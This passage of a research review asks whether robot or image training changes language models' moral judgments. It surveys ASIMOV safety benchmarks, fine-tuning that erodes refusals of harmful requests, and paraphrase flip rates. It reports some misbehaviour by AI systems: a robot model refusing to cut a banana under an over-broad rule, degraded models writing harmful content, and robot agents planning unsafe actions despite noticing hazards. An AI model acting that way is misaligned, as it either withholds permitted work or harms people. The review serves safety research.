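*Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on mechanics questions generated with a physics simulator. The models tried many answers, and training strengthened whatever led to good ones. On mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 40.0% for Qwen3-30B and from 19.8% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. This is better evidence of transfer than the household study, because people wrote the Olympiad problems for another purpose. But as in that study, the simulator only supplied questions and answers, and the models never acted in it.

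*Inducing Causal World Models in LLMs for Zero-Shot Physical Reasoning* (2025) instead adds a separate component for physical cause and effect to a language model, and reports that the combination scored higher than the original model on PIQA, the test of practical knowledge about objects. The gain could come from the added component, without any change in the model's own concepts.

The most direct test of learning by acting, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), had a negative result. The study started from the idea in cognitive science that a learner has to interact with an environment to understand how it works. It compared vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated environment with models that had learned without interaction. Interaction improved performance on the trained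 task, but neither kind of model reliably did better on related tasks, even when those tasks looked similar and followed the same physical principles. If learning by acting does not carry over between simple physical tasks, there is little reason to expect it to improve judgments about fairness or cruelty.

### What robot training erases

Robot training can severely damage a model's earlier abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) tested vision-language models before and after training them only on robot movements. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. As with Chameleon's navigation score, a result this far below chance suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers rather than that it had forgotten what objects look like. Researchers would need to examine its internal representations to find out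 how much knowledge remained.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) explains why these models also learn to neglect language. One demonstration may contain hundreds of camera images, each with its own movement, but only one instruction. The model can often predict the movement from the image alone, so it learns to ignore the words. *MAPS* (2025) cites earlier work in which robot models were oversensitive to how people phrased instructions, rather than showing the stability that physical experience might be expected to bring. This is a sign that they had learned the form of the instructions and not their meaning.

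### Protecting what the model knew

Driess and colleagues traced part of the damage to the action expert. Its weights start out random, so its early errors are large and uninformative. In ordinary training, corrections based on those errors also change the weights of the attached vision-language model. When the researchers told a robot trained this way to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

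Freezing the vision-language model protects it, but a robot trained this way scored 0% at folding shirts because the model's existing representations lacked information that the movements required. The researchers' solution, knowledge insulation, gives the action expert access to the vision-language model's internal states but prevents the action expert's training corrections from changing that model. The vision-language model still learns about movement by predicting actions represented as symbols, and its training on ordinary images and text continues. Robots trained with this method followed instructions better than those trained without the block, and the earlier design needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach the same performance.

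*What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) calls this the clearest controlled result on the problem, but notes there is little evidence on whether knowledge from the web survives robot training. Driess and colleagues inferred that the knowledge had survived because the robots followed instructions and handled unfamiliar objects well. They did not use text to test the models' general knowledge or moral judgment.

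It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from training on ordinary data. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* treats this training as an effective remedy, but *TwinBrainVLA* found that mixing robot data with an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the loss. The two papers used different models and training set-ups, which may explain the disagreement.

*Actions as Language* writes movements in ordinary language instead of special symbols, and it uses LoRA to limit changes to the model. An otherwise similar model that used special symbols also kept most of its ability to answer questions about pictures but was worse at using that knowledge to act, so keeping a concept does not guarantee that a robot can act on it. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a *Pokémon* character, the model with special symbols succeeded 30% of the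 time, compared with 60% for the model that used ordinary language.

### Preserved concepts or better ones

All of these methods are designed to preserve the model's existing knowledge. The best evidence of improvement comes from Google DeepMind's embodied reasoning models, which are vision-language models with extra training for understanding physical scenes and planning. They output text, and a separate model controls the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compared one of these models with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, as the planner in the same kind of robot system. Planning failures fell from 25.5% with Flash to 9% with the embodied reasoning model.

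Better planning may come from a better understanding of objects and actions, or from practice at writing robot instructions. The report also found that the model trained to produce movements understood the world less well than the embodied reasoning model, though it was also smaller. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the same division of labour in Google DeepMind's current robots, where the model that learns most directly from movement does not do most of the reasoning.

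None of these studies shows that learning to move improved a model's use of a concept in text. An obvious test would use ratings of how strongly words involve parts of the body, since language models' ratings agree poorly with people's. A researcher could collect a model's ratings before and after robot training, provided that the model could still answer afterward.

### Testing what a robot should do

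*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV, a set of questions from Google DeepMind that is the closest thing to a moral test in robotics. Some questions show a picture and ask whether an instruction is undesirable. Others are written scenarios based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and must decide whether to put up warning signs. The rest are dilemmas, such as whether an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible should take over the world's economy.

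The study also tested robot constitutions, lists of plain-language rules that a model receives along with the question. To write rules automatically, the researchers started with images of homes and offices from videos recorded by robots and people. A model suggested something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The model then proposed good and bad instructions for the scene and a rule against the bad ones. In some versions, it also looked for cases where a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule. For example, Asimov's law against injuring humans might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery.

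The table shows how often answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model, matched human labels. For the last column, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to obey its constitution if it had one.

| Rules provided | Normal instructions | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

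The study's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the bottom row. Under normal instructions, Asimov's laws added only 1.5 points and the 128 generated rules only 4.1. The much larger gains in the last column show that written rules can override an instruction to judge badly, but not that the model understood harm better. The comparison slightly favours the constitutions because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question.

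Rules can also mislead a model. During a live demonstration, a model refused to approve cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule to be careful with fragile items.

### Where the good scores come from

A model can score well on ASIMOV without physical experience. Without a constitution, two general-purpose models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with people on about 90% of the injury questions. Both had trained on images as well as text, so this result doesn't show how much each kind of data contributed.

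Results from ASIMOV-2.0, a later version, suggest that text contributes a great deal. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. In videos, GPT-5 scored 40 points lower and Claude 27 points lower at recognising risks. The models did worst when they had to apply a robot's physical limits to a picture, for example by pointing only to objects its gripper could hold safely. They broke the stated limits in at least 38.6% of cases.

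These scores may overstate how well the models handle difficult judgments. Five people rated each written scenario, and the researchers removed scenarios on which the raters disagreed too much. This filtering makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes many of the cases that would reveal most about values.

Jindal and colleagues then improved an embodied reasoning model with just 200 pairs of pictures and limits. Each pair came with written reasoning that listed the objects, marked which ones met the limit and gave the answer. They also used reinforcement learning to penalize the model for pointing at a forbidden object. The resulting model broke fewer limits than any of the major models tested. It improved through worked examples and a penalty, without handling objects and seeing what happened.

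*Gemini Robotics* (2025) comes closest to a before-and-after test. It reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash and the embodied reasoning model built from it performed similarly on ASIMOV, although the embodied reasoning model had also trained on similar questions. For a newer pair, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports similar compliance with rules against harmful content, but significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people's safety. Neither comparison isolates the effect of learning to move, because these models again output text and their extra training data covered various embodied reasoning tasks.

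### Recognising danger and acting on it

A model that gives the right verdict may still act badly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a test in which the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of openly hazardous tasks. In another test it covers, many systems noticed a hazard but planned unsafe actions anyway. People's written answers to moral dilemmas also differ from what they do in virtual reality, so good answers on ASIMOV would be weak evidence of good behaviour even in a person.

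The problem persists in recent models. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and concluded that using such models to control robots poses serious safety risks. In one example, Claude dropped a phone into water.

Google DeepMind's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a model's actions as well as its verdicts. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it checks whether the model refuses tasks that break operating limits, stops the robot when a person is too close, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their model halted a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. Stopping at a set distance is useful for safety but requires very little moral judgment.

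### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare a model's moral judgments before and after training on physical action. A good study would train several copies of one vision-language model on different data. The first copy would train on robot recordings, the second on the same recordings with the movements shuffled so that they no longer matched the images, and a third on written descriptions of the same events. All the copies would need the same protection against forgetting, and none should receive safety rules or moral examples during training.

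The researchers would then give every copy, and the original model, the same text questions in several wordings. Some questions would be about objects and movement, some about physical harm, such as leaving a pan handle over the edge of a stove, and some about wrongs that cause no physical injury, such as reading a friend's diary. If only the copy with correctly matched movements improved on the moral questions, the link between action and observation would be the likely cause. If the copy that read descriptions improved just as much, the information would matter more than the experience.

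The choice of recordings would matter too. Robots in these studies mostly clear tables, fold shirts and put things in drawers, and the people steering them try not to hurt anyone, so the data contain few harmful actions and hardly any victims. A simulator could safely include both, but its developers would have to decide how a simulated person reacts to being pushed or deceived. The model would then learn partly from the developers' ideas about harm.

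## Whether image training changes moral judgments made from text

Researchers have compared models' answers to the same text-only moral questions before and after training on images, but not before and after training on robot movements. In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported that training on images made language models more truthful and more ethical even when no image was present. Their models are small and old by current standards, but few later studies have examined the same question.

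### Six models before and after

Tu and colleagues tested moral judgment with ETHICS, a collection of text questions about commonsense morality, justice, duty, utilitarianism and virtue. According to *Decomposed Trust* (2025), the commonsense part has 3,885 test scenarios, each one sentence to six paragraphs long. The model has to label the action in each scenario "wrong" or "not wrong". Tu and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, which measures how often models repeat common misconceptions.

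The researchers started with three language models of 3 or 7 billion weights and an instruction-trained version of each. They first trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned pictures. Then they trained the projector and language model together on 80,000 examples from the LLaVA project, which consist of conversations about pictures, descriptions of them and reasoning questions. In this stage they either updated all the language weights or used LoRA. They removed the vision encoder and projector for the tests, so only the language weights affected the answers.

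The table shows percentage scores before training, after full training and after LoRA. The TruthfulQA figures are one of three scores in the study.

| Model | ETHICS: before | Full | LoRA | TruthfulQA: before | Full | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 50.4 | 59.1 | – | 34.1 | 35.8 | – |
| Vicuna 7B | 66.6 | 60.4 | – | 47.0 | 35.8 | – |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.8 | 65.4 | 46.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
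| LLaMA 2-chat 7B | 58.5 | 65.2 | 58.6 | 44.6 | 41.0 | 44.6 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 45.6 | 58.1 | 45.7 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 35.6 |
| OpenAlpaca 3B | 44.0 | 46.8 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 38.0 |

The headline result was that LLaMA 2 with picture training beat LLaMA 2-chat, which Meta had trained on more than a million human-annotated examples, but no single version did so on both tests. The fully trained version scored higher than LLaMA 2-chat on ETHICS but lower on TruthfulQA, and the LoRA version did the reverse. Picture training lowered Vicuna's scores on both tests.

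### Where the gain came from

Tu and colleagues also trained models on the same conversations, descriptions and questions without the pictures, and these models did nearly as well. Adding the pictures raised scores by an average of 2.5 points across the tests, whereas LLaMA 2's total gain on ETHICS was 19.6 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the text.

Training on the text of 20,000 LLaVA conversations, without the pictures, raised LLaMA 2's ETHICS score by about 15 points. Tu and colleagues say this text is still grounded because it describes real pictures. That is possible, but language models helped write the conversations, as Zong, Bohdal and colleagues note in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), so a small model might simply have learned to answer questions the way a better-trained model does. Training on 20,000 conversations about tax law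 or cooking would help show whether the link to pictures mattered.

The scores also converged, which better moral concepts would not easily explain. Vicuna is LLaMA with extra training on 125,000 conversations. The two models started 16.2 points apart on ETHICS and finished 1.3 apart, with identical TruthfulQA scores. LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 2-chat started 12.7 points apart and finished 0.2 apart. Full training on the LLaVA data apparently overwrote much of the earlier instruction training and left both models in each pair answering in about the same way. This was an improvement for some models and a loss for Vicuna. The two 3B models, however, moved further apart.

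Four of the six models started with scores near or below chance. As with the text-only Llama's PIQA score, these low scores may reflect how the models answered rather than what they had learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) shows how much the way a model answers can affect its score. Its method, which uses neither pictures nor human moral labels, raised accuracy on the commonsense part of ETHICS from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. Both gains are larger than any in Tu and colleagues' study.

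Full training also damaged some of the models' other abilities. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 47.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 36.8% to 27.7% on MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25%. If training made a model favor one answer over the other, that could lower its BoolQ score and raise its ETHICS score at the same time. OpenAlpaca, whose BoolQ score hardly changed, also gained little on ETHICS.

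A single ETHICS score can also hide large differences between the parts of the test. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one model averaged 65.5%, almost the same as LLaMA 2 after training on images. It scored 86.8% on virtue and about 70% on commonsense morality and utilitarianism, but only 49.7% on duty and 50.1% on justice. The duty and justice scores stayed the same to three decimal places while the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity in eleven steps, so the model was probably giving the same answer to every question in those parts. Tu and colleagues report only one ETHICS score per model, so it is unclear whether LLaMA 2 improved on justice or only on the easier parts.

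### Newer models and other tests

No repeat of the ETHICS comparison seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and the closest recent work measures other things. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) further trained two vision-language models to rely more on pictures. The models' TruthfulQA scores barely changed (45.86% to 46.01% for one, 46.53% to 46.42% for the other). *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) kept the amount of ordinary text fixed and varied the amount of picture data from none to 75 billion tokens, the small units into which models divide their input. The average score on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same at all six model sizes, while performance on spatial questions improved.

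Wu and colleagues also measured how well their twin models, trained with real or blank pictures, predicted ordinary text. The relative difference in error averaged −0.006% and never exceeded 0.13%. The text included books and web pages, which contain plenty of moral argument. If pictures greatly improved a model's grasp of moral language, the model might predict those arguments better, but an average over so much text could easily hide the improvement.

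Results for matched pairs on other social and moral tests are scarce:

| Text questions about | Comparison | Change with image training | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong (ETHICS) | Tu and colleagues, full training | Five models up by 2.8 to 19.6 points, one down by 6.2 | Most of the gain appeared without pictures |
| Social interactions | Roy and colleagues, larger Llama pair | Up by 13.6 points | Meta says it froze the language weights |
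| Basic social knowledge (EWoK) | Bylinina, nine tiny models | Between −1.4 and +0.3 points | Only 10 million words of training text |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | None known | | |
| Moral-foundations vignettes | None known | | |

The main text-only test of social reasoning is Social IQa, which *Social Genome* (2025) describes as covering people's motives, intentions and actions. It would be useful to compare Social IQa scores between models that differ only in whether they were trained on images, because moral judgments often depend on what someone meant to do.

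Moral-foundations vignettes are short stories about different kinds of wrongdoing, such as cruelty, cheating and disloyalty. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave 116 of them to leading models and compared the answers with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. Most models placed more weight than people did on care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Within each company, larger and more capable models gave answers that differed more from the human ones. A comparison of matched text-only and vision models would need to control for general capability, because a more capable vision model might differ more from people for reasons unrelated to image training.

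Moral tests of vision-language models usually compare the models with each other. *REVAL* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 such models on moral questions with pictures but did not include the language models they came from. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) compared its picture-based results with text-only tests, including MoralChoice, and found that models' scores differed less on the text tests. A vision-language model and the language model it came from might therefore get the same score on a text test even if they differ on harder cases.

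### Weaker refusals

There is more evidence on refusals, and it seems to contradict Tu and colleagues' findings. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and training on images often undoes some of this. Zong and colleagues gave the same text to three vision-language models and the language models they were built on. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that only sound alarming, such as how to shoot a photo. They counted a request as answered if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

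| Original → vision-language model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

Zong and colleagues suspected that LLaVA's training data contributed to its harmful answers, and a classifier flagged 247 of the training examples as unsafe. Removing the harmful examples and retraining the smaller LLaVA model reduced its rate of harmful answers only slightly, from 26.5% to 22.5%.

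Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered both the text and the pictures in the LLaVA data before training Llama 2 Chat on it (*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*). Harmful answers to text-only requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on average across two tests, from 6.5% to 26.2% on one and from 10.9% to 58.1% on the other. Refusals of harmless questions fell from 68% to 19.6%. The average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%, so the rise in harmful answers was not part of a general decline in ability. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) also found more harmful answers in three vision-language models, each built on a different language model.

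The figures depend heavily on the set-up. In Zong and colleagues' study, the original Llama 2 Chat refused about 32% of the harmless XSTest questions, less than half the rate that Lee, Kim and colleagues report. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the refusal rates in the two studies were about 9% and 25%. In both studies, image training led to more harmful answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Current models are much better at refusing harmful requests, at least in text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested five recent Qwen vision-language models, which refused between 85.6% and 99.6% of harmful text requests and at most 6.1% of harmless ones. The smallest model refused the fewest harmful requests. These results don't include matching text-only models, so they can't rule out that image training weakened refusals and later safety training restored them. Either way, the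 finished models need not be unsafe.

### Harmless text can do the same

Images may have little to do with the loss. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) trained Llama 2 Chat separately on three harmless datasets, for one pass each. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary text instructions, while LLaVA contains instructions about images. GPT-4 then rated the model's replies to 330 harmful requests. The share with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly, and from zero to 18.8% after LLaVA. The final rate was highest after LLaVA, but it exceeded the rate after Alpaca by only about nine requests. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so the gap isn't evidence that images have a special effect.

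Even the layout of the training answers can affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, trained three chat models on harmless text about medicine, programming, science and Singaporean culture. After training on the science data, Mistral's rate of harmful answers rose from 16.0% to 46.7%. The researchers then had another model rewrite the same training answers as itemised lists without changing their meaning. Trained on this version, Mistral gave harmful answers 12.2% of the time, less often than before any extra training. But a similar rewrite of the programming data slightly increased harmful answers from Qwen2.

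Many answers in the Singaporean data included phrases such as "as an AI". Llama-3 trained on a reformatted version of that dataset gave harmful answers 3.1% of the time when the phrases were kept and 39.3% when they were removed. Li and colleagues suggest that such phrases remind a model of the identity it learned during safety training. Conversations about photographs probably contain few of these phrases, and their absence, rather than the photographs, might explain part of the damage.

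Images may still matter, because *CFA* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a single narrow task made vision-language models forget much more than text-only ones. It tested general abilities rather than refusals, so it is unclear whether the same holds for safety training. Researchers could also use Tu and colleagues' control here, by training one copy of a chat model on picture conversations and another on the same conversations without the pictures, then counting each copy's refusals.

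### Refusing less and judging differently

One of the requests in Lee, Kim and colleagues' tests was for a light-hearted message mocking a roommate's private habits. The original Llama 2 Chat refused and talked about respect and privacy, while the version trained on pictures wrote the message. This doesn't show that the picture-trained version had lost the concept of privacy or thought mocking people was fine, since a person may also write something unkind on request while knowing it is unkind. To find out what the model thinks of the message, a researcher would also have to ask the model to judge it.

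XSTest offers another way to separate the two possibilities, because it includes both harmful and harmless requests. A model that refuses less often but still tells them apart has changed its threshold for refusing. One that answers both kinds equally often has lost the distinction, at least in its behaviour. Psychologists separate these with a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of harmless requests answered) − z(share of harmful requests answered)

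The function z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% about 1. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. The d′ calculated from Zong and colleagues' results rises from 1.95 to 1.98 for the smaller Vicuna pair and from 2.28 to 2.33 for the larger one, and falls from 2.36 to 2.19 for Llama 2 Chat and MiniGPT-v2. These changes are small, so the models remained about as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though they became more willing to answer both.

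Lee, Kim and colleagues' results for Vicuna 7B fit this pattern less well. Harmful answers rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while refusals of harmless questions fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%. d′ is less meaningful here because the harmful and harmless requests came from different tests, but a uniform shift in willingness should still have affected both. Freezing layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 Chat during image training kept harmful answers to 41.3%, compared with 58.6% without freezing. Earlier work had linked these layers both to recognising harmful requests and to refusing them, so this result does not establish whether recognition or refusal changed.

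Comparing two studies gives some further support to the idea that refusals and verdicts can change separately. When Tu and colleagues trained LLaMA 2-chat with LoRA, its ETHICS score moved from 58.5% to 58.6%. MiniGPT-v2, which was also made by training LLaMA 2-chat with LoRA, answered over five times as many harmful requests as the original model. But the two projects used different image data, and 58.5% is close enough to guessing that ETHICS might have missed a real change. Testing both refusals and verdicts on one trained model would be much more convincing.

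Researchers could also examine the model's internal representations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) summarises earlier work by Reblitz-Richardson on the text-only model OLMo-2, in which simple probes could distinguish moral from neutral content even at the model's first layer. The probes' accuracy stopped rising early in training, but Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the model's internal numbers and found that its moral representations kept developing after that point.

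This noise test measures one kind of robustness directly, and researchers could run it on a chat model before and after picture training. If refusals fell but the moral information withstood as much noise as before, the training had probably changed the model's habit of refusing. The probes would need to separate right from wrong, because telling moral content from neutral content is much easier. *MMAligner* (2026) attributes the drop in refusals when a picture is present to a failure of the safety mechanism, not a failure to recognise harm.

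### Human-like similarity and learning values

Even if image training doesn't improve moral verdicts directly, it might make human values easier to learn later. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) considers inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from what they do. Suppose a robot watches someone walk around a lawn instead of across it. If the robot has no concept of newly sown grass, it may conclude that she enjoys long walks. The paper shows formally how ignoring such differences leads to systematic errors about values, and it proposes inferring a person's concepts and values together. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that AI systems need to share people's concepts before anyone can align the systems' values.

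In a related experiment, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*) collected people's value judgments of actions described in text, and had people and several language models judge how similar the actions were. Artificial agents then learned by choosing actions and receiving rewards based on the human value judgments. Agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's chose fewer harmful actions while learning and generalised better to new actions. This held for morality in general and for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

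A simplified example with invented numbers shows why similarity matters. An agent has learned how people rate two actions, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and must estimate how they would rate a third, repeating a friend's secret over dinner. It averages the two known ratings, weighting each by how similar that action is to the new one.

| Known action | Rating | Weight from people's similarity judgments | Weight from visual similarity |
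|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a friend's diary without asking | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Telling a joke over dinner | +0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Estimate for repeating the secret** | | **−0.52** | **+0.46** |

With people's similarity judgments, the estimate is 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.52, so the agent avoids the betrayal without trying it. If it uses visual similarity instead, it expects approval and may repeat the secret before learning otherwise.

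The argument therefore supports image training only if it brings the similarities a model finds between actions closer to those people find, in morally relevant ways. So far there is little evidence that it does. In Qin and colleagues' matched pairs, image training hardly changed the arrangement of concepts, although the study covered everyday categories rather than actions. Wynn and colleagues' experiment used text, and text-only models already agree closely with people about which words refer to good and bad things. Images might still help with judgments about physical violence, since punching and kicking look alike and people judge them similarly.

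A model can also share people's concepts without sharing their values. A con artist may understand trust very well and still exploit it. Wynn and colleagues show that an agent rewarded according to human values learns them more easily when its similarity judgments resemble people's. Researchers could adapt the experiment by taking similarity judgments from both models in a matched pair, giving each set to an identical agent, and counting the harmful actions each agent chose before learning to avoid them.

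## Whether judgments survive rewording and pressure

Two people who ask a model whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary might get opposite answers if they word the question slightly differently. If training on images gives a model more robust concepts, this should happen less often. The flip rate measures how often the answer changes when the question is reworded, but a raw flip rate also includes changes that the rewording didn't cause.

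### Separating wording from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different verdicts. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 200 moral questions, repeats them word for word, and then paraphrases them. The verdict changes on 5% of the exact repeats and 12% of the paraphrases. Only the 7-point difference can be attributed to the wording.

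Subtraction slightly understates the effect of wording, because chance sometimes cancels a change that the wording caused. If there are two possible verdicts, and wording and chance act independently, the share of verdicts that the wording reverses is

w = (0.12 − 0.05)/(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 0.078

or 7.8%. The small number of questions is a bigger problem. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point excess runs from roughly 2 to 12 points.

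Unless we subtract the verdict changes that happen by chance, image training could look helpful when it isn't. If the vision-language twin of this model changed its verdict on 9% of paraphrases and 2% of exact repeats, its raw flip rate would be lower, but its excess would still be 7 points, so it would be less random but just as sensitive to wording. Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, also makes it less random.

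Whether a verdict should stay the same also depends on the kind of change. A paraphrase or a new answer format should not alter it. A change of narrator is less clear-cut, since the way people tell their own story can reveal something about them. When the change is social pressure, an objection is sometimes a good reason to reconsider.

### Everyday dilemmas told in different ways

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other models made 129,156 judgments about who was at fault.

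Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Short additions meant to sway the judge, such as a claim that friends took the narrator's side, flipped 10.8%. Changes in point of view flipped 24.3%.

The researchers conclude that the surface flips are largely within the range of chance, because the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of the original posts. But those figures count every post on which three identical runs were not unanimous, while each edited post was run only once and compared with the majority verdict. Nearly all of the splits were two to one, so a fourth run should differ from the majority on only a third to two-thirds as many posts. Chance would then produce flips on an average of 2.8% to 5.5% of posts, rather than 8.3%, so surface edits probably did change a few verdicts.

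The effect of point of view is much too large to be chance, but models may be responding to the style of a forum post as much as to who is speaking. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. A rewrite that kept the first person but removed the forum's special vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?" still flipped 21.3%.

Changes to the answer format had similarly large effects. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that tells a model how to behave, changed 22.5%. When the researchers gave the models the post without instructions or a list of verdicts, 55% changed. Some of those changes may be errors in sorting free-form advice into categories, since two people who sorted the same replies agreed on only 66.1% of them.

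Verdicts also flipped much more often on posts where blame was unclear. Across all the edits, 54% of "no one at fault" verdicts changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other person. A model's flip rate therefore depends partly on how many such posts the test includes.

### Models that take images and models that don't

Two of the four models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accept images. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B work only with text. The last column of the table removes the estimated effect of chance from the flips caused by a change in point of view:

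| Model | Takes images | Flips after a change in point of view | Posts with split verdicts on exact repeats | Excess over chance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 17.2% | 3.9% | 14.6 to 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 22.8% | 6.2% | 18.7 to 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 27.0% | 13.4% | 18.1 to 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 30.2% | 9.8% | 23.7 to 26.9 |

The models that take images have lower raw flip rates, but much of DeepSeek's apparent disadvantage comes from its randomness, and its corrected range overlaps with Claude's. This pattern does not appear with other changes. All four models flipped on 7% to 8% of surface edits, and moving the instructions affected GPT-4.1 the most (39%) and Claude the least (11%).

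Even a clear gap between the models could not be attributed to training on images, because the models come from four companies. Fine-tuning alone can change how easily a model's verdicts flip. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared three text-only models built on the same pretrained version of Mistral. Two of them, Zephyr and OpenHermes, changed their verdicts more often than the third when a dilemma's context changed. Comparing Qwen2.5-72B with its vision-language version on the same posts would be more informative and easy to do.

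### Smaller paraphrase tests

More recent models look steadier, but there is much less evidence about them. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models ten moral scenarios, each in two wordings with the same meaning. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs, whether or not it reasoned at length first. DeepSeek-V3.1, a text-only model, scored the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepts images as input.

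Ten pairs are too few to separate good models from mediocre ones. A model that changes its verdict on a quarter of all paraphrases would still get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts. The single mismatches could also be chance, because some models changed their verdicts on up to 7 of the study's 100 scenarios when Madur repeated the same prompt.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, ran a larger paraphrase check on a narrower kind of decision. In one scenario, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it, and the model must say which it would deal with first. Human raters always chose the object in such cases, while models often chose the person or animal, even though it was in little danger.

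The researchers had a model rewrite 285 of these questions and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted as equivalent. They then tested four models on them. The share of answers that put the person or animal first changed by between −5.6 and +2.1 points, and every confidence interval included zero. For Jev 1.13, the model with the largest change, the interval was very wide, from −22 to +10 points. These overall shares also don't measure how many individual answers changed. If 30 answers switched from the dog to the e-reader and another 30 switched the other way, the share would stay the same.

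For the same choices, the researchers also inserted a sentence into each model's reasoning saying that living beings take priority over property. This raised the share of answers that put the person or animal first by 19 to 38 percentage points across four models. Reminders of the physical facts had much smaller effects. So a model may give similar answers to paraphrases and still change its answer when a general principle is added to its reasoning.

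### Rewording descriptions of what a picture shows

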